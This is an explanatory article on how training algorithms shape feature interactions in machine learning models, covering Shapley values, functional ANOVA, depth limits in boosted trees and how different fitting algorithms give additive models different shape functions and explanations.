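# How training shapes feature interactions in machine learning models, and what that means for explaining them

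## Feature interactions, learning algorithms and explanations

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers. Its inputs, called features, might be a patient's age, a word in a film review or a patch of an image, and its output might be a price, a probability or a score for a class. Training sets the adjustable numbers so that the outputs match example data. Part of the trained model's output depends on each feature separately, and part, which statisticians call an interaction, depends on several features jointly. For example, two medicines may each be safe alone but dangerous together, so a model that predicts side effects well has to account for more than the sum of their separate effects.

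The idea of interactions is much older than machine learning. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) recounts that John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert used factorial designs, experiments that cover every combination of the treatments, in agricultural research at Rothamsted in the 1840s. In 1926 Ronald Fisher argued that such designs were the only way to learn about interactions. An experimenter who tries one fertiliser at a time never finds out what two of them do together.

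Modern models learn feature interactions without anyone specifying them. Which interactions a model learns depends on the data and the training procedure. Two procedures can produce models that fit the data equally well but combine the features differently. This matters to anyone who has to explain a model's output, for example to an applicant refused a loan, because the most popular explanation methods give one number per feature and don't show how features interact.

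### Main effects, interactions and additive models

Tsang and colleagues give the example of "not good" in a review. The word "good" normally raises a model's estimate of how positive the review is, but after "not" it lowers the estimate. The two words interact because the effect of one depends on the other.

Formally, a function contains an interaction among a group of features if it cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature in the group. For two features, this means that f(x1, x2) cannot be written as g(x1) + h(x2). By this definition, sin(x1 + x2) contains an interaction even though it does not multiply the features. A main effect is the part of the output that depends on one feature alone. The order of an interaction is the number of features it involves, and "higher-order" usually means three or more.

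An additive model has main effects and nothing else:

f(x) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fd(xd)

People regard such models as easy to read, because they can plot each f as a curve and add up the heights. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, describe progressively less simple models that add functions of two features, then of three, and so on up to some order k. They report that functions of one or two features are often enough for tabular data, but that additive models fell far short of ordinary networks on an image task (classifying birds). The number of candidate terms grows quickly with k. With 25 features, there are 300 possible pairs, 2,300 triples and 12,650 groups of four.

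Whether a model is additive depends on the scale used for its output. Logistic regression sums the features' contributions to the log-odds of an event, then converts the total into a probability. The features don't interact in the log-odds, but they do in the probability, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability a lot near 0.5 and very little near 0.99.

### AND against a sum

Two functions of two bits show what goes wrong when an explanation ignores interactions. AND returns 1 only if both bits are 1, and the other function adds 0.5 for each bit that is 1.

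| x1 | x2 | AND | 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose we want to explain why the output at (1,1) is 1. An attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to that output. The best-known attribution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a coalition's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features. The method needs a value v(S) for every set S of features. A simple choice is the model's output when the features in S keep their actual values and all the others are set to a baseline, which stands in for "absent". With baseline (0,0), v of the empty set is the output at (0,0), v({1}) is the output at (1,0), and so on.

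The calculation then reveals the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. For AND, revealing x1 first leaves the output at 0, and revealing x2 then raises it to 1. In the reverse order, x1 raises the output from 0 to 1, so each feature averages 0.5. For the sum, each feature adds 0.5 in either order, so the averages are the same.

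The two explanations are identical, but the one for AND is misleading. A person told that each bit contributed 0.5 would expect the output to fall to 0.5 if one bit flipped. That is true of the sum, but the output of AND falls to 0.

No other way of averaging could have avoided this. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) lists four axioms that single out the Shapley value, and two of them are enough to determine the result here. The attributions must add up to the change in output from the baseline, and features that play symmetric roles must get equal shares. Since the change is 1, each of the two features must get 0.5, which leaves no room for information about their combination.

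(A different baseline can make the numbers differ without curing the problem. If "absent" means "averaged over fair coin flips", AND gives 3/8 to each bit and the sum gives 1/4. But the additive function 0.75·x1 + 0.75·x2 − 0.5 also gives 3/8 to each bit at (1,1), so the interaction in AND stays invisible.)

### Measuring an interaction by masking

To see the interaction, one has to ask what the pair does beyond what its members do. The masking formula makes this exact. For a set S of features,

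I(S) = Σ over T⊆S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T)

where |S| is the number of features in S. For a pair the sum has four terms: v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither). AND gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The sum gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0. For single features the formula gives 0 and 0 in the case of AND, and 0.5 and 0.5 in the case of the sum. So everything that AND does at (1,1), relative to this baseline, is interaction.

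Mathematicians call this quantity the Möbius transform or the Harsanyi dividend. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) state two facts that explain the Shapley result. First, the values of I(S) over all subsets of the unmasked features add up exactly to the model's output. Second, a feature's Shapley value is the sum of I(S)/|S| over all the sets that contain it, so each interaction is split equally among its features. AND's single interaction of 1 is therefore split into two halves, which look the same as two main effects of 0.5.

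With more features, the mixture gets harder to undo. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example x1 + 2·x2·x3, with independent features of mean zero, at the point (1,1,1). The product term contributes 2, which is split equally between x2 and x3, and x1 gets 1 for its main effect. The three attributions are equal, although changing x2 or x3 would move the output twice as far as changing x1 by the same amount.

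Enouen and Liu proved that SHAP, the popular family of methods built on Shapley values, can be used to answer every question about a class of functions only if no function in the class contains an interaction. As a practical check, they propose training an additive model on the same data. If it matches the black-box model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, the Shapley values are probably safe to interpret. Comparing predictions seems like the better test, because equal accuracy shows that the task does not require interactions, but not whether this particular model uses them.

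The alternative is to report the interactions as well. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced a table of SHAP interaction values, with one entry per pair of features and the main effects on the diagonal. The n-Shapley values of *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) range from plain Shapley values at n = 1 to the complete list of interactions when n equals the number of features. The complete list leaves out no interactions, but it has more than a million entries for 20 features.

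### The size of an interaction depends on the definition

So the interaction in AND is 1, given the baseline (0,0). A statistician might well answer that it is 1/4.

The statistician is using functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which splits a function into a mean, main effects and interactions relative to a distribution of the inputs. When features are independent, a feature's main effect is the function's average with that feature fixed, minus the overall mean. The interaction between two features is the average with both fixed, minus the overall mean and both main effects. If both bits are independent fair coin flips, AND has mean 1/4. Fixing x1 = 1 raises the average to 1/2 and fixing x1 = 0 lowers it to 0, so the main effect of x1 is +1/4 or −1/4, and the same holds for x2. The interaction is (x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5), which equals +1/4 when the bits agree and −1/4 when they differ. At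 (1,1), the mean, the two main effects and the interaction are each 1/4 and add up to 1.

Fumagalli and colleagues trace the method to work that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, applied it to AND and noted that in models with both main effects and pair terms, quantities can be moved between the two without changing any prediction. The same function can therefore have contradictory descriptions. To resolve this, they count as interaction only what no smaller group of features can account for. Under fair bits, AND and OR then have the same interaction apart from its sign. Each is the sum of main effects and a multiple of XOR, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 otherwise. The function 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 has the same main effects as AND but no interaction.

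The size of the interaction depends on the input distribution, even when the function stays the same. If the bits are still independent but each is 1 nine times out of ten, the interaction at (1,1) shrinks to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and accounts for about 5% of the variance of AND's output, compared with a third for fair bits. If each bit is 1 only one time in ten, the share is about 82%. The masking formula with a fixed baseline is the extreme case, in which all the probability is on (0,0).

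When inputs are correlated, the result also depends on how we average over the missing features. We can draw them from their overall distribution (the "marginal" version) or from their distribution given the features that remain (the "conditional" version). Fumagalli and colleagues work out both for a purely linear function and find that the conditional version gives an interaction whenever the inputs are correlated. In the two-bit example, if x1 and x2 always agree, knowing x1 is enough to know x2. Each bit alone then accounts for the full rise from 1/2 to 1, so an interaction of −1/2, which measures redundancy in the data, has to cancel the double counting.

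| How "absent" features behave | Interaction in AND at (1,1) | Interaction in 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent fair bits | 1/4 | 0 |
| Independent, each 1 nine times in ten | 0.01 | 0 |
| Bits always agree, conditional version | −1/2 | −1/2 |

Products are the standard way to write an interaction into a formula, and they need the same care. If x1 and x2 have means μ1 and μ2, then

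x1·x2 = μ1·μ2 + μ2·(x1 − μ1) + μ1·(x2 − μ2) + (x1 − μ1)(x2 − μ2)

and the two middle terms are main effects. They vanish only when both means are zero. Correlation spoils the product in another way: in the extreme case where x2 always equals x1, the product is just x1 squared, a function of one feature. Hence the rule in Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, that x1·x2 is a pure interaction only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero. AND is the product of two bits with mean 1/2, which is where its main effects come from. Code the same fair bits as −1 and +1, and their product has no main effects at all. The same paper warns against a common confusion: correlation between two features does not imply that they interact in the model, and an interaction does not imply that they are correlated.

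Interaction indices can disagree even when they use the same distribution. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) studies three-way XOR, which returns 1 if an odd number of three fair bits are 1. Knowing any two of the bits doesn't help predict the output. Some published indices therefore give every pair an interaction of 0, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs and give each one +1/4 or −1/4. Every pair interacts under the yes-or-no test of whether the function can be split into simpler ones. A claim such as "training weakened the pairwise interactions" therefore means little unless the reader knows which index and distribution were used.

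In a language model, the features are the words, sentences or documents of the prompt, and masking every combination of just 100 features would take 2^100 model runs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that only a few interactions matter for any one output. It applies a sparse Fourier transform to the model's outputs on masked prompts to find these interactions among about 1,000 features, whereas earlier interaction indices were limited to about 20. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) matches SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the model runs by fitting decision trees to the outputs and extracting the interactions from the trees. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) reports lower error than ProxySPEX on a benchmark of 54 datasets. Its method extracts interactions from the trees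 faster and, when this helps, corrects for what the trees miss.

### Model form, learning algorithm, training technique

A model's mix of main effects and interactions depends partly on its form, the set of functions it can represent. For example, an additive model cannot represent AND, and limiting a decision tree's depth limits how many features can interact. The mix also depends on the learning algorithm, which picks one function from that set, and on training techniques, which modify the algorithm. Examples of these techniques are a penalty on large weights and dropout (random masking during training).

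The two-bit example shows why the form and the data may not determine which function a model learns. Suppose the form is w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x1·x2, and the training data contain only two kinds of example, (0,0) with target 0 and (1,1) with target 1. Any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, including (0, 0, 1), which is AND, and (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is the sum. Gradient descent, the algorithm that trains neural networks, repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. If it starts from zero, all three weights receive the same nudges, because x1, x2 and their product all equal 1 in the only examples that produce any error. It ends at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is neither AND nor the sum and outputs 1/3 at (1,0). Adding a small penalty on w3 alone moves the result almost all the way to the sum, while penalizing w1 and w2 instead moves it almost all the way to AND.

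All three solutions have zero error on the data. At (1,1), with baseline (0,0), each feature has a Shapley value of 0.5 in all three. A training procedure's inductive bias is its tendency to return some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

The choice of learning algorithm can also change explanations on real datasets. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to predict a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 of the genes plus noise. They fitted one linear model with a lasso penalty, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and another with an elastic net penalty, which shares the weight among them. Both models were linear, but their Shapley values spread the credit differently. Neither model has interactions, so the example concerns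 main effects, but the mechanism is the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that an attribution is a fixed function of the model and the input, but the model is itself a sample from a learning algorithm.

### What an explanation may be about

People who ask for an explanation of a model may want to know about the fitted function, the computation inside the model, or the data and the world it describes.

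An explanation of the fitted function describes which outputs the model gives for which inputs. Loan applicants need this kind of explanation if they want to know what would have to change for a bank to grant the loan. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on peer-to-peer loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and then set the top-ranked features to their average one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when the rankings came from a version of Shapley values that breaks the correlations between features than when they came from the conditional version, because the conditional version gives credit to features that the model never uses. In a separate model of mortality, it gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input.

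That flaw can be useful when the question is about the world, as when a biologist is choosing genes for the next experiment and cares little which ones a particular model used. In the leukaemia experiment, the conditional version applied to the lasso model recovered more of the 40 genes that drove the response, because it gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped.

*A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Enouen and Liu, 2026) distinguishes between asking why a network made a prediction, in terms of its inputs, and asking how, in terms of its internal parts. A circuit can produce AND on two bits by multiplying them, by computing max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), or by looking up the answer in a four-row table. On those four inputs, every masking experiment gives the same result for all three, so no measure of interaction can distinguish them, and identifying which one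 the model uses requires examining its internal parts.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the fitted model computes, whether or not the result looks sensible to people. Every interaction value above can be computed from the fitted function, a way of treating absent features and a choice of index, without knowing how the function was learned. Researchers disagree about whether that makes the training history irrelevant to an explanation.

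## Boosted trees: how depth limits which features can interact

The maximum depth of each tree is a training setting that puts a hard limit on the interactions a boosted tree model's fitted function can contain. These models are a standard choice for tabular data. *Random Planted Forest* (2020) reports that 17 of the 29 winning solutions posted on the competition site Kaggle in 2015 used XGBoost, a library that trains boosted trees. The same paper suggests that boosting works well partly because shallow trees limit interactions.

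### How trees grow and add up

A decision tree sorts inputs by yes-or-no tests, called splits, on single features, such as whether age is below 40. Each input ends up at a leaf, which holds the predicted number. The depth of a tree is the largest number of splits on any path from its root to a leaf.

Nobody can compare all possible trees, so libraries grow them greedily, one split at a time. The algorithm starts with all the training examples in one leaf and tries every feature and every threshold. For squared error, it scores each candidate split by

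gain = S_L²/n_L + S_R²/n_R − S²/n

where n is the number of examples in the leaf, S is the sum of their errors (target minus current prediction), and L and R mark the two sides of the split. The gain is the amount by which total squared error falls if each side then predicts its own average. The algorithm makes the split with the largest gain and repeats the process on each side, until it reaches the maximum depth or no split gains enough. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* gives a more general formula, which covers other losses and subtracts a penalty for each extra leaf.

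With one training example for each of the four inputs, a tree can fit AND perfectly in two splits. The first split, on x1, gains 0 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The second, on x2 within the side where x1 = 1, gains another 1/2.

Boosting combines many such trees. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) describes a version that starts from a constant, fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the model, and repeats. It never changes an earlier tree. The final model is a sum of trees.

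### Why depth limits the order

A leaf contributes its value times a product of conditions, one for each split on the path to it. In a tree of depth 2, a typical leaf contributes

v · [x1 ≥ a] · [x2 < b]

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A path with d splits tests at most d different features, so each leaf depends on at most d features. The model is the sum of all the leaves of all the trees. For any group of more than d features, every term in that sum leaves out at least one member of the group, so by definition the group does not interact. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, use this fact to rewrite tree ensembles as main effects and interactions.

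A thousand trees of depth 2 contain no interaction above order 2. Boosted stumps, which are trees with a single split, form an additive model. Adding trees makes the curves finer but doesn't raise the order of interaction, even in the limit of infinitely many trees. *What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?* (Ki and Guntuboyina, 2025) describes a class of functions that extends finite sums of trees to infinite ones, and these functions still combine products of a limited number of threshold conditions.

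The limit applies to each path, not to the whole tree. If the root splits on x1, the left branch on x2 and the right branch on x3, the tree uses three features but contains only two pair interactions. (Some authors count leaves instead, which gives a looser limit: a tree with L leaves has interactions of order at most L − 1.)

Features on the same path can interact, but the leaf values determine whether they do. For binary features, a tree that splits on x1 and then on x2 in both branches, with leaf values 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, computes 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, which has no interaction. XGBoost's *Feature Interaction Constraints* therefore goes too far when it describes all features on a shared path as interacting.

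Limiting depth can reduce accuracy. Friedman tested boosted trees of five sizes on 100 randomly generated functions of ten inputs. Stumps were the most accurate on 8 of the functions, trees with three leaves on 2, and trees with 6, 11 and 21 leaves on 30, 31 and 29. The stumps' error was on average 23.2% above the best for each function, compared with 2.4% for six-leaf trees. *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (2021) nevertheless recommends a depth of at most 3, partly because higher-order interactions are hard to interpret. The default in the H2O library is 5, according to its page *Gradient Boosting Machine (GBM)*. With 25 features, a depth of 5 allows 53,130 different five-way interactions.

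Deep trees can beat stumps even when the true function is additive, so a better score from deep trees on some dataset is only weak evidence that the features interact in the world. *Comment* (2008), a reply to a review of boosting, reports a simulation in which an additive function described the true boundary between the classes, but stumps made more errors than larger trees and also overfitted more. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015) reports the same for AdaBoost, an older boosting algorithm, when the labels are noisy. Its explanation is that large trees, unlike stumps, can fit a mislabelled example without disturbing the predictions around it.

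### Exclusive-or

A depth of 2 allows pair interactions, but it doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will find them. Suppose the target is XOR, again with one example for each of the four inputs. A split on x1 puts one 0 and one 1 on each side, so the gain is 1/2 + 1/2 − 4/4 = 0, and a split on x2 also gains 0. An algorithm that requires a positive gain stops there and predicts 1/2 for every input. More rounds of boosting don't help, because the next tree has no first split with a positive gain either. Yet if the algorithm split on x1 anyway, splitting on x2 would gain 1/2 on each side and the fit would be perfect. XGBoost's introduction warns of edge cases that fail because the algorithm considers one feature at a time, and an answer in the forum thread *Is that possible to fit a xor problem with xgboost?* confirms that XOR is one of them.

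Boosted stumps also predict 1/2 everywhere on XOR, but for a different reason. They can only represent additive functions, and no additive function has a lower squared error on XOR than the constant 1/2. The depth-2 model can represent XOR, but the learning algorithm doesn't find it. On AND, boosted stumps do better and approach −0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2.

Real data are rarely so balanced. If the example (1,1) appears twice, splitting on x1 gains 1/2 + 1/3 − 4/5 = 1/30, and without a penalty on leaves the tree then fits XOR perfectly. But when a dataset has many irrelevant features, some of them will probably give larger gains by chance. A depth-2 tree that splits on one of those first has only one split left on each path, so it can't split on both bits along the same path.

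Feature subsampling, in which each tree or each split may use only a random subset of the features, changes these odds. If each tree gets 5 of 10 features, a given feature is available in half of the trees, a given pair in 2/9 and a given triple in 1/12. Sampling by tree therefore gives the model fewer chances to learn high-order interactions. But it can help with XOR by removing a stronger feature that would otherwise have been used for the first split.

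### Importance scores and the order of splits

The order of the splits also affects impurity importance, a popular explanation that credits each feature with the gains of the splits that use it. In the tree for AND, x1 has an importance of 1/4 and x2 has 1/2, although the two bits play the same role. If the algorithm had broken the initial tie the other way, the scores would be swapped. In a tree that fits XOR, the feature used first has an importance of zero, and all the importance goes to the other feature.

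Impurity importance therefore depends partly on how the algorithm built the tree, so two trees that compute the same function can have different scores. Shapley values depend only on the function, once we choose how to treat absent features.

Split selection is also biased towards features with many distinct values. A yes-or-no feature offers one possible split, while a feature with 1,000 distinct values offers 999. The best of 999 chance gains is usually larger than a single one, so a feature with many values can look important even when it is irrelevant. Bühlmann and Hothorn (2008), in *Boosting Algorithms*, point to conditional inference trees as a way to choose features without this bias.

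### Additive in the score, not in the probability

Tree depth limits interactions in the sum of the trees. In yes-or-no classification, that sum is usually a logit (the log-odds), so, as in logistic regression, features that don't interact in the logit can still interact in the probability. For example, if boosted stumps learn the logit −4 + 2·x1 + 2·x2, the effect of x1 on the logit is the same whatever the value of x2, but its effect on the probability depends on x2.

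| x1 | x2 | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With baseline (0,0), the interaction in the logit is 0 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. In the probability it is 0.5 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018, or about 0.28. Each bit alone raises the probability by 10 percentage points, and both together raise it by 48.

Applying a cut-off to an additive score can make the features interact in the final decision. In this example, a bank that rejects applicants whose predicted risk is above 0.3 is using an AND rule, and lowering the cut-off to 0.1 makes it an OR rule. The scoring model is still additive, but an applicant who wants to know what would change the decision has to consider both features together.

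### Choosing which features may interact

Depth limits how many features can interact, and other settings control which ones. In XGBoost, the constraint [[0, 1], [2, 3, 4]] lets features 0 and 1 share a path only with each other. XGBoost's documentation mentions regulation as one reason to exclude an interaction even if it improves predictions.

Features in different groups can still interact if the groups overlap. According to the same documentation, under [[0, 1], [1, 3, 4]] a path that splits on 0 and then on 1 may then split on 3, because 1 belongs to both groups. H2O's page *interaction_constraints* says that H2O's boosting algorithm checks the whole branch in such cases and that XGBoost does not. Anyone who needs to be sure that two features don't interact can check that they never share a path in the trained trees.

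A more selective approach is the GA2M, an additive model with terms for a chosen set of pairs:

f(x) = f0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

The second sum includes only the selected pairs. A quick way to score a pair is to fit the main effects first, cut both features in two, and measure how much the averages of the four resulting cells reduce the remaining error. This finds XOR immediately because it evaluates the two cuts together. *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes another filter and reports that it is better at capturing the underlying interactions. If a filter rejects a pair, the model has no interaction term for it, though the two features may still interact in the data.

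Boosted trees of depth 2 have the same form as a GA2M, but Yang and colleagues point out that the two are fitted differently. Explainable boosting machines, a widely used kind of GA2M, fit the main effects before the pairwise interactions, while ordinary boosting fits both in whatever order reduces the error most.

### Exact interaction values

A tree model can be explained without running it on every combination of masked features, because each leaf depends on only a few features. Suppose absent features take fixed baseline values. A leaf whose path uses d features then has at most 2^d different masked outputs, or 32 for a depth of 5. Any group that includes a feature from outside the path has an interaction of exactly zero in that leaf. Summing the interaction values over all leaves gives exact values for the whole model, and averaging those over many baselines gives the marginal version.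 The SHAP interaction values of 2018 covered pairs of features. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) extended efficient computation for trees to Shapley interactions of any order.

For a depth-2 model, the main effects and pair interactions then fully account for the score. The conditional version doesn't have this guarantee and can give nonzero interactions even for boosted stumps when the features are correlated.

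Yang and colleagues compute the functional ANOVA version for the entire model at once. They group the leaves by the features they use and add up the leaves in each group. For the AND tree, this gives a table for x1 and x2 that is 1 where both bits are 1 and 0 elsewhere. They then move the average of each row and column from the table to the corresponding main effect, repeating this until nothing changes. With equal weights, this leaves the same interaction of ±1/4 that AND has under fair bits.

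The computation grows quickly with the number of features in an interaction. With 50 split points per feature, a pair requires a table of 2,601 cells, and a group of four requires 6.8 million. Yang and colleagues therefore stop at depth 3.

### Dividing the inputs into simpler regions

Interactions also make popular explanation methods disagree about the same model. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot et al., 2024) compares partial dependence, which fixes one feature and averages the output over the others, with SHAP and with permutation importance, which replaces a feature's value with random ones. It shows that partial dependence counts only a feature's main effect, SHAP adds an equal share of each interaction involving the feature, and its version of permutation importance adds each of those interactions in full. For the AND of two fair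 bits at (1,1), the three methods therefore give x1 scores of 1/4, 3/8 and 1/2, respectively. The methods always agree on an additive model, so disagreement between them proves that the model has interactions.

The proposed remedy, the FD-Tree, is a shallow decision tree that divides the inputs into regions where the model is closer to additive, and each region gets its own explanation. In a depth-2 ensemble, features interact only in pairs, so a single split on a yes-or-no feature removes all of its interactions. The split fixes that feature within each region, which turns each of its pair interactions into a main effect of the other feature.

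A model of hourly bike rentals shows the benefit of splitting the data. Across the whole dataset, permutation importance ranked "working day" second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. Every FD-Tree split on "working day" first. After the split, the effect of the hour peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) uses similar data to show how a single average curve hides this difference.

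Laberge and colleagues trained 60 random forests and boosted ensembles on six datasets and fitted 540 FD-Trees to them. The FD-Trees reduced disagreement more than random regions did, and more than the regions of an ordinary regression tree fitted to the model's output. These comparisons were necessary because outputs vary less within a small region, which shrinks all the explanations and the gaps between them. The drawback is that users have to understand several explanations instead of one.

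FD-Trees also grow greedily, but exclusive-or (XOR) causes trouble for them at three bits rather than two. If the model computes XOR of two bits, splitting on either bit leaves an additive function on each side. With three bits, the first split leaves a two-bit XOR on each side, which is just as far from additive as before, so the split appears useless. A depth-2 ensemble cannot compute three-bit XOR, so knowing the depth rules this case out.

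### Provable explanations

A limit on interactions may also make it feasible to prove that an explanation is correct. A sufficient explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the model's decision, however the other features vary. The smallest such explanation is the most useful. For AND at (0,1), x1 alone is sufficient, but at (1,1) both bits are needed.

In an additive model, the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision when fixed is easy to find once we know how far each feature could lower the score. Suppose the score is 5, the decision changes below 0, and four features could lower the score by 4, 3, 1 and 0.5. Together, the last three can lower it by only 4.5, so fixing the first feature is enough. The same method works for neural additive models, which use a small neural network for each feature's curve, but a verification program has to bound each network's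 output.

In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied such models with interactions. A feature may then appear in several terms, and the value that lowers one term may raise another. They proved that even if each interaction involves fewer than some fixed number of features, finding the smallest sufficient set is as hard in the worst case as for unrestricted neural networks. Under standard assumptions, it takes exponentially many calls to a verifier, each of which solves an NP-hard problem. The theorem doesn't specify the fixed number, so it leaves open whether pairwise interactions alone are enough to make the problem this hard.

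They found two ways around this. One is a stricter definition of sufficiency, which takes each term's worst case separately, even if a shared feature then has different values in different terms. Suppose two terms share x2 and equal −2 and 3 when x2 = 0, but 3 and −2 when x2 = 1. Their sum is always 1, so x2 can vary without affecting the result. The stricter test adds the two worst cases, gets −4 and rejects the explanation. It never accepts an insufficient set, but it may require more features than necessary.

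The other way keeps the ordinary definition and requires the interacting features to form small, separate groups. The number of solver calls then grows only linearly with the size of the model. Low-order interactions can still form larger groups. For example, the pairs (1,2), (2,3) and (3,4) share features, so they form one group of four features.

The method for separate groups found smaller explanations on average than two greedy searches across nine tabular datasets, when features outside the explanation could move by at most 0.1. On the credit dataset HELOC, it needed 21% of the features, while the greedy searches needed 55% and 62%. On California Housing, it took about 50 seconds and the greedy searches took about 10. On bike rentals, raising the order from 2 to 4 improved the accuracy score from 0.916 to 0.930. The method solved every case at orders 2 and 3 but was much harder to run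 to completion at order 4.

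## Additive models: one model form, nine fitting algorithms, different explanations

Boosted stumps, like all additive models, have no interactions in their score, so each feature's effect is a single curve, called a shape function. Algorithms with nearly the same accuracy can produce different curves from the same data, even though the curves seem to explain each model completely. One reason is that when two features are correlated and carry the same information, the data don't determine how much of the effect belongs to each, so the split depends on the algorithm.

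### Two copies of one feature

Suppose a dataset contains the same measurement twice, so that x1 = x2 in every row, and the target is y = x1. The model w1·x1 + w2·x2 fits perfectly whenever w1 + w2 = 1.

Ridge regression adds a small penalty on w1² + w2². For a given total w1 + w2, the penalty is smallest when the weights are equal, so each copy gets 1/2 (or slightly less, because the penalty also shrinks the total). The lasso penalizes |w1| + |w2|, which is the same for every split of a given total into nonnegative weights, so the split depends on the solver. A solver that starts from zero and optimizes one weight at a time puts all the weight on whichever copy comes first.

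Suppose each boosting step fits a line to the remaining error using one feature, then adds that line to the model, multiplied by a fraction η, the learning rate. Greedy boosting picks the feature that reduces the error most. Copies of the same feature always tie, so if the software breaks ties in favour of the first column, x1 ends up with all the weight.

Cyclic boosting takes the features in turn. The first step gives x1 a weight of η and leaves 1 − η of the target unexplained. The next step gives x2 a weight of η(1 − η) and leaves (1 − η)². Continuing forever gives

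w1 = η + η(1 − η)² + η(1 − η)⁴ + … = η / (1 − (1 − η)²) = 1/(2 − η)

w2 = (1 − η)·w1 = (1 − η)/(2 − η)

| Algorithm | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, tiny penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lasso | any split | the rest |
| Greedy boosting, ties go to the first column | 1 | 0 |
| Cyclic boosting, η = 0.01 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 |
| Cyclic boosting, η = 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows that taking turns shares the credit only if the learning rate is also small. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) originally combined the two. *InterpretML* (2019), which presents the software package of that name, explains that the order of the features does not matter when the learning rate is very low. In this example the order still matters, but only by half a percentage point.

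*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) adds that the cyclic procedure limits the effects of collinearity (correlation between features). It does this by dividing credit evenly between the correlated features, but an even split is not necessarily correct. Here the target was x1 by construction, and greedy boosting happened to find the true weights. If the column order had been reversed, it would have given all the credit to x2.

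The models in the table make the same predictions as long as the copies agree. Suppose the copies come from two sensors, and the second fails and reads 0 when the true value is 1. The greedy model still outputs 1, but the ridge model outputs 0.5. The explanations differ because the fitted functions differ, and each explanation is faithful to its own model.

### Nine algorithms, ten datasets

Chang, Tan and colleagues compared nine ways of fitting a generalized additive model (GAM) in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2021). A GAM is an additive model whose sum can be a transformed quantity such as the log-odds. They used ten yes-or-no classification datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice, with 457 to 284,807 rows each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, given here as a percentage.

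| Name | How it fits the curves | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | Boosted one-feature trees, cycling through the features | 86.6 |
| XGB | XGBoost stumps, choosing the best feature each time | 86.6 |
| XGB-L2 | XGBoost stumps, each offered one random feature | 86.5 |
| Spline | Smooth cubic curves | 86.5 |
| FLAM | Step curves with a penalty on the size of each jump | 86.4 |
| EBM-BF | Like EBM, but "best first": the next tree uses the best feature | 86.2 |
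| LR | Straight lines (logistic regression) | 85.3 |
| iLR | A separate weight for each of up to 255 bins per feature | 85.2 |
| mLR | One weight per feature, applied to the average target in each bin | 83.5 |

The average scores of EBM, XGB, Spline and FLAM are within 0.2 points of each other. XGBoost with trees of depth 3, which can use interactions, also averaged 86.6, so the additive form lowered scores only slightly on most of these datasets. The clearest exception was MIMIC-II, a set of intensive-care records, where a random forest reached 86.0 and the best additive model reached 83.5.

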